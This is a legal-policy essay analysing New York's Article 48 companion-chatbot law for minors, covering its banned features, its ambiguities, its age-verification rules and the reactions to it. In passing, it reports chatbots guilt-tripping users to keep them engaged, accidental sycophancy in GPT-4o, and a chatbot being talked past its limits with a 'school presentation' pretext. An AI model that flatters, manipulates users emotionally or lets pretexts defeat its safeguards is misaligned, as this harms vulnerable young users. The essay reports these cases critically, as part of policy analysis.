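A chatbot that calls itself a child's boyfriend or therapist clearly breaks this rule. It is less clear whether "I'm your math tutor" does. The company could say that "tutor" describes what the software does, but a tutor is also a professional and, to a child, someone with authority. The sportswear brand's chatbot Coach, imagined earlier, has a similar problem, since its name was on the original list of examples. The name at the top of the screen may not be an output, but a message that says "Coach here, ready to train?" certainly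 is.

The word "implying" extends the item to replies that never name a relationship. Kim and colleagues showed children a friend-like chatbot that wrote "I care", which probably breaks items (a) and (b). Their plainer version would probably comply with both.

### Opinions and emotional appeals

Item (c) covers outputs "framed as the covered AI companion's personal opinions or emotional appeals", whether or not the user prompted them. A chatbot that answers a goodbye by making the user feel guilty makes an emotional appeal. De Freitas and colleagues studied such replies, and the Harvard Gazette's article on their study, *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), takes its title from this kind of language. Two of the companies in the study, Chai and Replika, have millions of active users.

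The rule on opinions covers prompted outputs, so a chatbot can't give its own view even when a child asks for it. Whether a reply breaks the rule depends on its wording. "I think your second paragraph is weak" risks breaking it, while "Your second paragraph doesn't support your thesis" doesn't, although both express the same judgment. The ban may make a chatbot seem less like a person with its own views, but it won't stop the chatbot from influencing what a child thinks.

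"I think the answer is 12" expresses uncertainty about a fact, so a court would probably not call it a personal opinion. If a student asks for a moving speech to raise money for an animal shelter, the emotional appeal is the student's, not the chatbot's.

### Flattery, and "I'm proud of you for telling me that"

Item (d) forbids outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The bill defines neither word. In ordinary use, flattery is excessive or insincere praise, so telling a child that a correct answer is correct isn't flattery. Whether "This is a strong essay" breaks the rule depends on how good the essay is, so an enforcer may have to assess its quality to prove flattery.

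Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026) describes sycophancy as "repeated, uncritical reinforcement". This definition isn't in the bill, but if the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, used it in the debate, companies could cite it to argue that a single compliment isn't sycophancy. However, the article is an AI-generated summary that calls him "Boris" and wrongly says that the bill takes effect immediately.

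Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, which asks whether a chatbot telling a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or prohibited flattery. If the child has just said that classmates are bullying her, speaking up took courage, so the praise is neither excessive nor obviously insincere, and item (d) probably doesn't apply.

This reply is more likely to violate other items. "I'm proud" suggests that the chatbot feels a human emotion, contrary to item (a). The people who say "I'm proud of you" tend to be parents, teachers or friends, so it may also imply a relationship under item (b). The reply is therefore probably unlawful, but for expressing pride rather than for giving praise. "Telling someone was a good step, and a teacher or parent can help stop this" would keep the encouragement without claiming any feeling.

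CCIA also complained that nobody could objectively judge whether a chatbot prioritizes flattery "over the user's safety". The sponsors had removed that condition in May, seven weeks before CCIA's letter. The enacted ban covers more replies without it, but applying the ban no longer requires weighing flattery against safety.

### Unprompted questions about feelings

Item (e) bans "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and other content about the user's emotions, if they "go beyond a direct response to a user prompt". A chatbot violates this ban if it tells a girl the capital of Peru and then asks whether she is lonely. If she says she is sad about her dog, the chatbot may discuss her sadness.

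Many conversations fall in between. Brinsa imagines a study assistant that acknowledges that an assignment is frustrating when the student hasn't mentioned frustration. If the remark is about the assignment, it isn't about the student's emotions. "You must be frustrated" is riskier, because the chatbot has guessed at the student's feelings and brought them up first.

A mood diary that asks "How are you feeling?" every evening probably falls under this item too. The item covers questions that are either unsolicited or unprompted. A teenager who turns on the reminder has in a sense solicited the question, but it is still unprompted because it doesn't follow a message from her. If she types "check in with me", the question becomes a direct response.

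This item could also discourage a question that might protect a child. If a boy writes that nothing matters anymore, the chatbot might ask whether he is thinking of hurting himself. The best reading is that the question responds directly to what he wrote. Article 48 also doesn't supersede Article 47 and its crisis protocol. But Article 47 doesn't require the chatbot to ask anything, so a cautious company might have it give him the hotline number without asking.

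### The memory rule and the peanut allergy

Item (f) restricts the use of information that a user disclosed to the chatbot "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session". It applies to information about physical health, mental health and well-being, and other "matters personal to the user". The New York State Senate's January announcement described a ban on "storing and use" of such data, but the text of the bill has only ever restricted use, so this item does not prevent a company from keeping the conversation.

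The two time limits are alternatives. Twelve hours is therefore the longest that a chatbot may use a personal detail, and the user's next session cuts that short. Suppose that a girl tells a chatbot at 8 a.m. that her parents are divorcing:

- At 4 p.m., in the same session, the chatbot may still take this into account.
- At 9 p.m., in the same session, it may not, because 13 hours have passed.
- At 8:10 a.m., in a new session, it may not either, although she told it ten minutes ago.

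As Brinsa notes, the bill doesn't define a session. A new one could begin when a minor opens a new chat, closes the app, logs out or stops typing for an hour. A company would prefer a definition that makes sessions long, but the twelve-hour limit applies regardless of session length.

The bill doesn't define "use" either. A chatbot usually rereads the earlier messages in a conversation before each reply, so at 9 p.m. the model may still be reading the 8 p.m. message about the divorce. If "use" means giving the model the message, every reply after 8 p.m. breaks the rule, even one about algebra. If it means letting the message affect a reply, only some replies break the rule, and it would be hard to tell which.

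The phrase "matters personal to the user" is as unclear as "session". It covers a student's fight with her father but not the causes of the French Revolution, and her trouble with fractions could be either personal or not. CCIA argues that rules like this would end tutoring that adapts to the student. That would be true if every wrong answer counted as personal, but a tutor could probably keep a record of completed lessons. Settings can also be personal. A boy who asks for short sentences because he is dyslexic reveals both a preference and a health condition, though the company might keep the preference and discard the reason.

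The Future of Privacy Forum's second example, also relayed by Brinsa, is more troubling. A child mentions a peanut allergy, then returns the next day and asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The allergy is information about her physical health that she provided herself. Even if she asks at breakfast, less than twelve hours later, she has probably started a new session. The item has no exception for safety, consent or a helpful purpose, so a chatbot that uses what she said the day before to warn her breaks the rule as written.

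The company can still warn her in two ways. The chatbot can say that the bar contains peanuts and ask whether she has any allergies. That question isn't about emotions, and her answer would be new information. But this works only if the chatbot gives everyone the warning, which is practical for peanuts and much less so for a rare drug interaction. Alternatively, her mother could enter the allergy on a settings page for parents. The item covers only information "acquired from the user", so it probably doesn't cover what a parent enters.

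In a related but worse case, a boy says on Monday that he wants to die and on Thursday asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous. Read literally, item (f) forbids the chatbot from treating Thursday's question more cautiously because of what he said on Monday. The company could reply that watching for continued risk is part of its Article 47 protocol, which Article 48 leaves in force. That argument may well succeed, but a company shouldn't need it to protect a suicidal child. A sentence allowing chatbots to use old information to prevent serious harm would solve both problems.

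### Features the attorney general may add

Item (h) covers "any other design feature" that simulates companionship or is deceptive to minors, if the attorney general identifies it in regulations. She might list a character that sends the first message each morning, or a synthetic voice that sighs. A chatbot that gives plain answers under a company logo would have few features for her to regulate.

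The sentence is ambiguous. If "as identified via regulations" applies only to deceptive features, then any other feature that simulates companionship is already illegal, whether or not she has listed it. The bill's history suggests that the phrase applies to companionship features too. In the original print, the matching item mentioned only companionship and ended with the same words about regulations, so they must have applied to it. Item (h) therefore probably forbids nothing until she adopts a rule.

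That reading also answers one objection in CCIA's letter, that the ban on simulating companionship is open-ended. In the enacted text, those words appear only in item (h), where a company would have a regulation to consult. The Business Council objected to the delegation itself, calling it a "continuously moving compliance target with no legislative guardrails". The law does limit her to adding features that simulate a relationship or can deceive a minor, but those limits leave her a lot of room.

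### Self-harm, secrecy, engagement and sex

Items (i) to (l) are the least controversial in principle, but some of their wording is loose. Item (i) covers outputs that promote, endorse or "facilitate" self-harm, suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse, or illegal drinking and drug use. A reply can facilitate something without approving of it. For example, the safe dose of a common painkiller is useful to a teenager with a headache, but it might also help one who is planning an overdose. The item doesn't mention the user's purpose, so a company can't rely on a user's claim that the information is for a school presentation, which was one of the excuses that worked on ChatGPT in the *Fake Friend* tests. The advice "If you drink at the party, don't drive home" assumes illegal drinking, but a court would be unlikely to call it facilitation because it is meant to prevent a death.

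Item (j) forbids encouraging a minor to keep the chats secret, "to self-isolate", or "to not seek help from licensed professionals or appropriate adults". CCIA pointed out that "self-isolate" could cover advice to stay home with an infectious disease. The word alone does cover that advice, but courts often read a word in light of its neighbors, which here concern secrecy and refusing help, so the objection isn't serious. "That scrape doesn't need a doctor" is a harder case, because it does encourage a child not to see a licensed professional. The word "appropriate" is useful because it lets a chatbot tell a girl not to confide in an uncle who hurts her.

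Item (k) covers outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". The wording is ungrammatical, but it probably means that a chatbot may not override its own protections to keep a child talking. This gives companies an incentive to adopt fewer guardrails, because a company that ignores its own strict rule about breaks can violate item (k), but would have nothing to override if it had never adopted the rule. The attorney general could fix this by setting minimum guardrails in a regulation, if her general rulemaking power extends that far.

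Item (l) covers outputs that "are, describe, or facilitate" sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material. It takes its definition of explicit conduct from federal law. The original bill cited a whole section of definitions, but print A cites only one paragraph, which Congress wrote for computer-generated images and which requires the conduct to be graphic or lascivious. Ordinary sex education, including instructions for using a condom, is therefore probably outside item (l). A romance that stops at kissing is also outside it, though a chatbot that plays the boyfriend violates items (a) and (b).

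### Does one stray reply count?

The law defines an unsafe feature as one or more "design features that, at any point during" an interaction, do one of the twelve listed things. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum has asked whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable.

The words "at any point" suggest that it could. The definition doesn't require a pattern, and most of the items describe outputs rather than anything a company built. The bill also defines "deceptive as to minors" as a kind of output, but items (g) and (h) apply the phrase to features, as if outputs and features were the same.

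The bill also has no "reasonable efforts" standard, so a company can't defend a forbidden reply by showing that it tried to prevent it. New York's legislators used that standard in Article 47, which requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts. Connecticut and Washington similarly require "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

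The other reading relies on the words "design features". The law forbids an operator to "provide" unsafe features, and people wouldn't normally call a one-off bad reply a feature of a product. If every bad output counted, the word "design" would add nothing, and courts try to interpret laws so that each word has meaning. On this reading, "at any point" means that a feature is unsafe even if it appears only at one moment, such as a guilt-inducing message when the user says goodbye. The attorney general would need evidence of how the company built the product, such as the model's instructions, training and test results.

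Whether the law applies to single replies or to a chatbot's design matters a lot because language models are partly random. Suppose a chatbot sends New York minors a million replies a day and flatters them in one out of every 10,000. The company breaks the law 100 times a day if single replies count, but may not break it at all if the design has to be at fault. If 5% of the replies were flattering, or 50,000 a day, the company could hardly deny that flattery is part of how its chatbot works.

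This doesn't mean the company must have wanted the behavior. OpenAI, for example, accidentally made GPT-4o sycophantic with an update. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* says that some cues are "so social they don’t register as design features". If only deliberate choices counted, much of the flattery that companies accidentally train into their models would be lawful.

"Design feature" is probably best read to include any tendency the product reliably shows, intended or not. This reading gives the word "design" a meaning while still covering behavior that training produced by accident. It fits item (f) easily, because a memory system is obviously a feature. Item (i) is harder. A single reply encouraging suicide might be a rare anomaly, but the attorney general would probably sue anyway and argue that a well-designed product couldn't have produced it. Until a court or a regulation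 settles the question, a careful company has to assume that one such reply may be enough to violate the law.

### Vague words and flat bans

The bill defines "person" and "minor" but not "flattery", "personal opinions", "emotional appeals" or "session". Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. In the report, carried by ABC News, she asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". CCIA made the same complaint more bluntly, saying that companies can't tell in advance whether they comply. (Whether the wording is too vague to be constitutional is a separate question.)

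The law also applies the same bans to minors of all ages. CCIA proposed covering only children under 13, the age limit in the federal children's privacy law. That would have excluded Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16, so the sponsors had little reason to accept it. As a compromise, the legislature could have applied the bans on human personas to everyone under 18 but let older teenagers ask a chatbot for an opinion or have it remember their interests.

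The sponsors' case for flat bans rests on how they think the harm happens. Their memo, as Brinsa summarizes it, describes chatbots that pretend to be sad when young users abandon them, using guilt to keep the users talking. Common Sense Media argues that constant validation speeds up a child's attachment and makes harm "harder to recognize". If they are right, the harm builds up over hundreds of replies, none of which looks dangerous, so a ban on harmful replies would miss most of them. For example, a filter would probably miss "come home", the phrase in Megan Garcia's lawsuit, but items (a) and (b) would have prohibited the romance that gave the words their meaning.

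Flat bans also put the burden on the company. Fox Rothschild notes that other states' companion laws require reasonable measures against risks such as romantic bonds and "excessive praise". A company can meet that duty with a policy and a record of its tests, even if its chatbot keeps flattering children. In the Assembly debate, Bores said that a company that can't make its chatbot safe for children shouldn't offer it to them, according to Citizen Portal.

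The sponsors' reasons for not requiring proof of harm don't explain why the bill leaves its main terms undefined. The bill could have kept the ban flat and still defined flattery as praise that the user's work or conduct doesn't support, and said that a session ends after a fixed period without messages. Neither change would have given companies a "reasonable measures" defense.

The law could also have used a test based on whose interests a feature serves. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe designs that exploit people's impulse to form relationships to get them to act in the product's interests "rather than their own". That description covers a guilt-inducing goodbye but not a peanut warning. However, the attorney general would then have to show whose interests each feature serves, and a company could claim that its affectionate character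 comforts lonely children. Article 48 avoids that argument by banning the affection itself, although this also bans some replies that are good for children.

The attorney general can fix some of these problems without the legislature, since the bill lets her make the rules needed to carry it out. She could define flattery, set the length of a session and specify how reliably a chatbot must show a tendency before that tendency counts as a design feature. The legislature would probably have to add any exception to the memory rule for health warnings, because an agency can't normally rewrite a statute.

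## How the law makes companies check age, and the objection that adults must prove theirs

A company can't tell from a typed message whether the writer is an adult. Article 48 therefore lets it offer the twelve restricted features only to people it has checked are adults. Section 1801 of the New York State Senate's print B sets the conditions, and section 1804 regulates the checks. LaCasse's report of the signing describes much the same age-checking rules, so they probably hadn't changed before the bill was signed.

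### Two conditions for every user

An operator may provide the banned features to a user in New York only if both of these are true:

- the user is not a covered minor, meaning that the operator doesn't actually know that the user is under 18;
- the operator has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a covered minor.

A company that never asks users their age meets the first condition for almost all of them, because it doesn't know their ages, but it fails the second condition for all of them. The table applies both conditions to four people.

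| User | No actual knowledge of a minor? | Permitted check? | May the company provide the features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl whom the company knows to be 15 | No | Irrelevant | No |
| A man of 45 whom the company hasn't checked | Yes | No | No |
| A woman of 45 who has passed a check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A boy of 16 who has passed a check undetected | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the company learns his age |

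The man gets the same chatbot as the girl because the company hasn't checked his age. The boy gets the adult version, and the company doesn't break the law by flattering him, because its liability depends on what it knew and whether it checked his age.

A company should not be able to satisfy the second condition by searching its own records and finding no sign that the user is a minor. It could argue that such a search is enough because "covered minor" depends on what the operator knows. But the condition requires methods permitted under Article 45, whose purpose is to establish age, and section 1804 refers to a determination of the user's "minor or adult status".

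The Business Council saw a contradiction between the two conditions and preferred California's SB 243, whose special duties toward children apply only when a company knows a user is a child. Under that approach, adults don't have to prove their age, but a company benefits from not finding out which users are children. New York's two conditions are compatible because the age check stops a company from deliberately avoiding that knowledge, while the knowledge test protects a careful company when a teenager gets through the check.

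It is less clear when a company "knows" a user's age. Suppose the 16-year-old boy later types "I turn 17 in March". The message is on the company's servers, but perhaps no employee has read it. The company could argue that it doesn't know his age unless a person has read the message, or at least a system built to detect ages has flagged it. The attorney general could answer that a company whose software processes every word can't claim ignorance of what its users write.

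The Article 45 rules might help her. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), from a privacy and civil liberties group, describes the proposed version of those rules as letting data in a platform's possession count as actual knowledge that a user is a minor, but not that a user is an adult. Article 48 uses Article 45's methods but not its definition of knowledge, though a court might still look to that definition.

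### Companies that don't need to check

Article 48 has no standalone requirement to check ages, so an operator that removes all twelve features for everyone in New York does not need to check anyone's age. An operator could also keep the features off by default and check only the adults who ask for them.

Article 48 would also allow a third company to demand proof of age before the first message and turn away anyone who refuses. Article 45 protects access more. Under that article, a social media platform can't exclude a minor just because a parent hasn't consented to an addictive feed, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026).

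Removing the features is hard because language models can produce flattery that their makers didn't intend. The bill leaves unclear whether a single reply can count as a violation. If it can, flattering an adult whose age hasn't been checked is as unlawful as flattering a child. Suppose the chatbot imagined earlier, which flatters users in one out of every 10,000 replies, also sends nine million replies a day to unchecked adults. That adds another 900 possible violations a day. Checking those adults' ages would make the 900 replies lawful, so even a company that wants a plain, impersonal chatbot has a reason to check ages.

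### The default rules from January 1

Article 48 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general's Article 45 rules don't start until January 25. Section 1804 supplies temporary standards for the 24 days between. During that time a company must use a "reasonable age assurance method", and the bill adds these requirements:

- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention, such as a teenager holding up a photograph of her father.
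- It must reasonably limit how much of the information the company keeps.
- The company may believe a user who claims to be a minor, but not one who merely claims to be an adult. Ticking a box marked "I am over 18" is therefore not enough.
- Users must have more than one method to choose from.
- At least one method must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

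The words "either" and "or" make the last requirement weaker than it looks. A company could offer a passport scan and a selfie, neither of which would keep the user anonymous. It could instead offer two methods that both need a passport, as long as an outside service handles one of them and tells the company only that the user is an adult. An adult without identification would then have no way to pass.

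A separate deletion rule still applies after January 25. Nobody may use information collected for an age check for any other purpose, and it must be deleted immediately after the attempted check unless another New York or federal law requires someone to keep it. The rule doesn't name the operator, so it probably also binds outside age-checking services. But it covers only information collected for the check, so a company that estimates age from old conversations can probably keep them, because it collected them for another reason.

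The default rules set no numerical limit on errors and don't require outside testing. In one respect, though, they are stricter than the final Article 45 rules that follow them. Those rules generally don't require a platform to offer several methods of checking age, according to KGI's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, a commentary from a research institute at Georgetown University. LaCasse reports that chatbot companies must use multiple methods, but that may be true only while the default rules apply.

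How long the defaults will apply is also open to argument. They operate "to the extent" that the attorney general's rules under Article 48 "or" Article 45 are not in effect. This most naturally means that the defaults apply only where neither set of rules does. It could also mean that they continue until both sets are in effect, so a cautious company would keep offering two methods until the attorney general settled the point.

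A lawsuit could prolong the gap. On November 23, 2026, NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, asked a federal court in New York to block the SAFE for Kids Act restrictions before they start, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026). If the court suspended the Article 45 age rules, chatbot companies would probably have to continue under the defaults. The outcome would be less clear if the court only barred the attorney general from enforcing those rules, because they might still technically be "in effect".

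### The attorney general's accuracy limits

The final Article 45 rules let companies choose the technology but limit how often it can mistake a minor for an adult. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*, from a trade publication, gives the limits:

| User's real age | Largest share that may pass as adult |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 or 15 | 2% |
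| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

The percentages leave out inconclusive results and people who refuse to provide data. A method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to cheat it. ZwillGen explains that an accredited outside tester must certify each method every year.

KGI objects that the 98% figure means little unless everyone knows which tricks the tester tried. A face scanner might catch every printed photograph but miss most of the convincing AI-generated videos. Its score would then depend mainly on how many of each the tester used.

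KGI's more serious complaint is that the rules don't limit how often a method can misclassify adults as minors. Testers must measure this error and platforms must offer an appeal, but a method can misclassify a large share of adults and still qualify. Because platforms face penalties only for classifying minors as adults, they have an incentive to choose a method that misclassifies too many adults.

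It isn't certain how much of this applies to chatbots. Article 48 requires "methods that are permissible" under Article 45 and its regulations, so the accuracy limits and yearly certification probably apply. The right to appeal may not, because offering an appeal is a duty of the platform rather than part of the method. If it doesn't apply, a 22-year-old wrongly classed as a minor by a chatbot company would have no clear right under Article 48 to challenge the result. The attorney general could probably add an appeal by regulation.

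### How the checks work

When the state released the final rules, it named several possible ways to check age, including government identification, images or video, and cross-checks of email addresses and phone numbers, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026). ZwillGen sorts the permitted methods into verification, estimation and inference.

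Verification relies on an official record. The user typically photographs a driver's license or passport, and software checks whether it looks genuine and reads the date of birth. Many services also ask for a selfie and compare it with the document's photo, which makes it harder for a boy to use his older brother's license. An official record is the most direct evidence of age, but it also reveals the user's name to whoever performs the check.

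Facial estimation doesn't require a person's name. Developers train a model on pictures of people whose ages they know, and the model then estimates a new person's age from a selfie or short video. Because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look much alike, a company usually has to set its cutoff above 18 to keep out 17-year-olds, which also keeps out some 19-year-olds.

If a model's estimates followed a bell curve around a person's real age, with a standard deviation of three years, about 37% of 17-year-olds would pass at a cutoff of 18, far above the 15% limit. Raising the cutoff to 21 would reduce that to about 9% and bring the model within the limits for the younger groups too. But it would also reject about 75% of 19-year-olds and 9% of 25-year-olds. Real models have different errors, but with any of them, a higher cutoff passes fewer minors and rejects more adults. Without a limit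 on wrongly rejected adults, the burden falls mostly on people in their late teens and early twenties.

Inference uses indirect clues to a user's age. For an email check, the user proves that she controls the address, and a service looks for signs that an adult has used it, perhaps with a bank or mortgage lender. A phone number can work similarly. These checks may be convenient for a 50-year-old with an old email account, but they can be inconclusive for a 19-year-old with few records. A child who borrows a parent's phone may also look like an adult.

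A platform can also infer age from activity it already records. For a chatbot, this might include the time of day someone writes, their vocabulary, and subjects such as homework or a pension. The user doesn't have to do anything extra, but the company has to analyze conversations that may be very private.

The public may never learn how often certified methods fail in New York. The certification reports will contain error rates and the results of attempts to cheat, but KGI notes that the rules don't require anyone to publish the reports. The percentages in the rules are the highest error rates the law allows, so a product may do much better. It may also perform worse with actual teenagers than it did in a test.

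### Illustration: 100,000 users

Suppose a chatbot company checks the ages of 100,000 people in New York, 90,000 of them adults and 10,000 minors, with 2,000 minors at each age from 13 to 17. Everyone gets a definite result. The method makes as many mistakes about minors as the rules allow, and it wrongly rejects 5% of adults. The 5% is chosen for this example because the rules don't set a figure for adults.

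| Group | People | Error rate | People in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 13 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Ages 14 and 15 | 4,000 | 2% | 80 |
| Age 16 | 2,000 | 8% | 160 |
| Age 17 | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| Adults | 90,000 | 5% | 4,500 |

The method lets 560 minors (5.6%) through, 460 of whom are 16 or 17. It also puts 4,500 adults, eight times as many people, in the minors' version, where they would make up nearly a third of users. This is mostly because the company has many more adult users than minors, so even a small error rate affects many adults.

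Inconclusive results could let many more minors through. KGI reports that a social media platform may presume a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it doesn't otherwise know the user is a minor. If that happened to 5% of the minors in this example, another 500 would get through, nearly doubling the total.

It is doubtful that a chatbot company can rely on the same presumption. Section 1801 requires the company to "determine" that the user is not a covered minor, and a failed test provides little evidence of that. The company could reply that the Article 45 rules treat the presumption as part of a permitted method. If the attorney general accepted that argument, teenagers would have a reason to make the tests fail, for instance by sitting in poor light.

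### The age prediction chatbot companies already use

When Florida sued, OpenAI said it already predicts ChatGPT users' ages and defaults to the more protective version when it isn't confident. Section 1801 similarly treats users of unknown age as minors.

OpenAI might therefore have to change less than a company that relies on a tick box, but its system doesn't automatically comply. From January 25, if the Article 45 rules take effect on time, OpenAI would probably need outside certification to treat someone as an adult based on the prediction. During the 24 days before that, the prediction might count as a reasonable method, but OpenAI would have to offer at least one other. The protective version would also have to leave out all twelve features.

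Age prediction is least useful when someone first uses a chatbot. A new user who types "hi" has revealed almost nothing, so the company can't yet determine that he is an adult and has to withhold the features at first. Someone who uses a chatbot without an account may never build up enough history for a prediction. A teenager who knows how the system works could also try to pass as an adult by talking about taxes and a mortgage for a few days.

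A prediction can also conflict with another check. Suppose a company's model gives a 90% chance that a girl is under 18, and a facial estimate then classes her as an adult. A 90% chance arguably isn't actual knowledge, so both conditions might be met. But if the company ignored its own model, it would have trouble showing that it had reasonably determined her age, so it would be wiser to ask for more evidence.

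EPIC favors using data that a platform already has, because fewer people would have to hand over new information. It wanted the attorney general to approve which data and inferences platforms could use, and it still would not have let adults simply declare their age. This seems a reasonable compromise for a social media feed, but less so for a chatbot, where the existing data may include someone's account of a miscarriage or an affair.

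### The objection that adults must prove their age

Groups that advocate for digital privacy and free speech have opposed online age checks in many states, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In New York, industry groups have objected too. NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* argues that to screen out minors, "every user must first hand over sensitive identifying information". The group warns that storing this information creates a target for hackers and a new way to track what people do online. The Business Council similarly argued that the chatbot bill's privacy and security risks to adults might outweigh its protection for children.

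NetChoice overstates the burden. A platform may be able to establish age from data it already has, and a user who never wants the restricted features may not need a check at all. But the objection is stronger for chatbots than for social media. An adult who skips the check on Instagram still gets a chronological feed, while one who skips it on a chatbot can't ask for an opinion on her cover letter or have it remember the next day what she said about her diabetes. These are ordinary uses of a general-purpose assistant, and many adults will probably submit to a check to keep them.

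EPIC takes a position between the industry and the state. It supports age checks and has filed two court briefs defending a similar requirement in California, but it argues that privacy depends on how companies carry out the checks. It asked New York to make clear that platforms could turn restricted features off by default and check the age only of people who want to use them. If a platform did ask for users' ages before letting them in, EPIC wanted them to be able to skip the question and use the platform with a minor's protections.

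Article 48 permits both arrangements but requires neither, so each company decides whether adults must prove their age just to ask for a recipe. If the legislature had adopted EPIC's second suggestion for chatbots, no adult would have to do so.

Deletion is the state's main protection against breaches, because hackers can't steal a passport scan that no longer exists. EPIC worried about the definition of deletion in the proposed Article 45 rules, which included removing a person's identity from the data. Researchers have repeatedly identified people from such "anonymous" data. The rules also let a platform keep a user's estimated age if the user agreed. Article 48 requires deletion without defining it, so the same dispute could arise over chatbots.

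According to Inside Privacy, the final rules still require social media platforms to keep some records for at least five years, including the method that confirmed a user's age status, the date and the result. If the attorney general applied this requirement to chatbots, a company would hold a record that a certain account belonged to an adult whose age had been checked. That record is much less dangerous than a copy of a passport. For someone who discusses his sexuality or his drinking under a false name, the check itself is the greater danger, because it might connect his real identity to the account.

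Adults without documents are better off under the final Article 45 rules than under Article 48's defaults, because the final rules require at least one method that doesn't use government identification, both for the first check and for an appeal. But an adult who has no license, looks young and recently changed her phone number could still fail every method.

When the attorney general's office proposed the Article 45 rules in September 2025, it said that Instagram and other platforms had begun using age checks voluntarily, which showed "the technical and financial feasibility" of such checks, according to Insurance Journal. It added that voluntary checks hadn't protected minors well enough. Common Sense Media, which supports both laws, called the final standards "strong and reasonable".

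That is a good answer to a large company that says it can't check ages, but a weaker one to small chatbot companies. EPIC noted that the proposed Article 45 rules exempted smaller platforms. Article 48 has no exemption for size. NetChoice warns that yearly testing burdens small services most, although a startup could avoid some of that cost by buying an age check that a vendor has already had certified. NetChoice also points out that the age-checking businesses quoted in the state's announcement profit from the rules, though NetChoice's own members would save money without them.

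The feasibility of age checks does not settle whether adults should have to prove their age. The case for requiring proof is strongest for a chatbot that poses as a lover, because any determined child could get past a self-declared age check by lying. It is much weaker for a chatbot that remembers a user's peanut allergy. If the legislature removed harmless uses of memory and ordinary opinions from the list of restricted features, fewer adults would have to show a company their face or passport, and children would lose little protection.

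## The signing, the reactions and the comparison with California

Governor Hochul signed the chatbot bill on Wednesday, October 28, 2026, along with one requiring security protections on internet-connected baby monitors, according to *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots* (2026). Gioino dates both signings to Tuesday, but ABC News and Yanes date them to Wednesday.

### What Hochul said the law does

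In her news release, Hochul said that no company should be "peddling chatbots to kids" that encourage self-harm or pretend to be "their friend or more", Yanes reports. According to LaCasse, Hochul presented the law as building on the SAFE for Kids Act. In earlier remarks, transcribed in Grabien's *‘Save Them from That’*, she said that young people's first relationship was no longer with a human being and that "we have to save them from that". She also spoke of "banning access to AI chatbots". Article 48 does not ban access, since a minor can still use ChatGPT if OpenAI removes the twelve features.

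Her release apparently left out one of the most disputed bans, which stops a chatbot from giving minors its personal opinions. Yanes and Gioino both quote the release, and neither mentions this ban or the attorney general's power to add features to the list. A parent who read only these two reports would learn that a chatbot can't pose as her son's girlfriend, but not that it can't tell him which of his two essay titles it prefers. ABC News does mention the ban on opinions. Gioino describes the flattery ban as covering replies "built to keep kids engaged", but item (d) of print B applies to flattery whatever its purpose.

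Otherwise, the news reports match print B on the main bans, the age checks and the penalties. Nothing in them suggests that Hochul and the sponsors agreed on large changes, though the legislature could still pass chapter amendments in 2027.

### The election and Congress

Hochul signed the bill six days before Election Day, while running for another term. Bloomberg Government noted in June that she had made reining in large technology companies a main theme of her campaign. The bill carried little political risk because no legislator had voted against it.

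A prompt signature in June would have given companies more than six months to prepare instead of about nine weeks. Hochul may not be responsible for the whole delay, since the legislature decides when to deliver a bill.

Congress had done little to regulate AI, and ABC News describes state legislatures as filling the gap with consumer protection laws. Governors acknowledge that the federal government could do more than they can. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) presents New York's 2026 session as a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating particular uses of AI, such as companion chatbots and using personal data to set prices.

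### Supporters

Jim Steyer, who founded and runs Common Sense Media, called the law "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country", ABC News reports. His group helped draft the bill. It had also joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure, according to a bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

The bill's sponsors had a political interest in its success, especially Alex Bores, who was running for Congress when it passed. Kristen Gonzalez had argued that New York must ensure "innovation does not come at the expense of children's safety" (Hoodline, 2026).

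Adam Raine's parents, who were suing OpenAI over his death, welcomed New York's law. They had also supported California's new law, which they called "a serious and much needed step forward" in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, so their support for New York's law is not evidence that they prefer its flat bans to California's approach.

Yanes reports that Melinda Person, president of New York State United Teachers, said children deserve to build "real human connections without technology getting in the way". Her union's members work with the children the law protects, and they also have a professional stake in how much teaching schools hand over to AI.

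### Opponents and chatbot companies

Tech:NYC, the trade group that warned of limits on tutoring, homework and coding tools, called the law deeply flawed and said it raises First Amendment problems. Its members Google and Meta run general-purpose assistants that the law covers, so they would have to pay for new versions, age checks or both. That gives them a financial reason to object, but the warning about tutoring may still be right.

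CCIA, which had asked Hochul in July to veto the bill, also argued that the law could push minors toward companion chatbots run from abroad or sold on a gray market. Article 48 applies to a foreign company with users in New York, but the attorney general would have trouble collecting a penalty from one with no office or money in the United States. The same argument would apply to almost any restriction on chatbots for minors, so its strength depends on how many teenagers would switch to those chatbots.

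Most minors probably wouldn't look for a replacement, since Common Sense Media's October survey suggests that few are very attached to chatbots. But those few would have the strongest reason to look for one, and they are the ones the law's supporters most want to protect.

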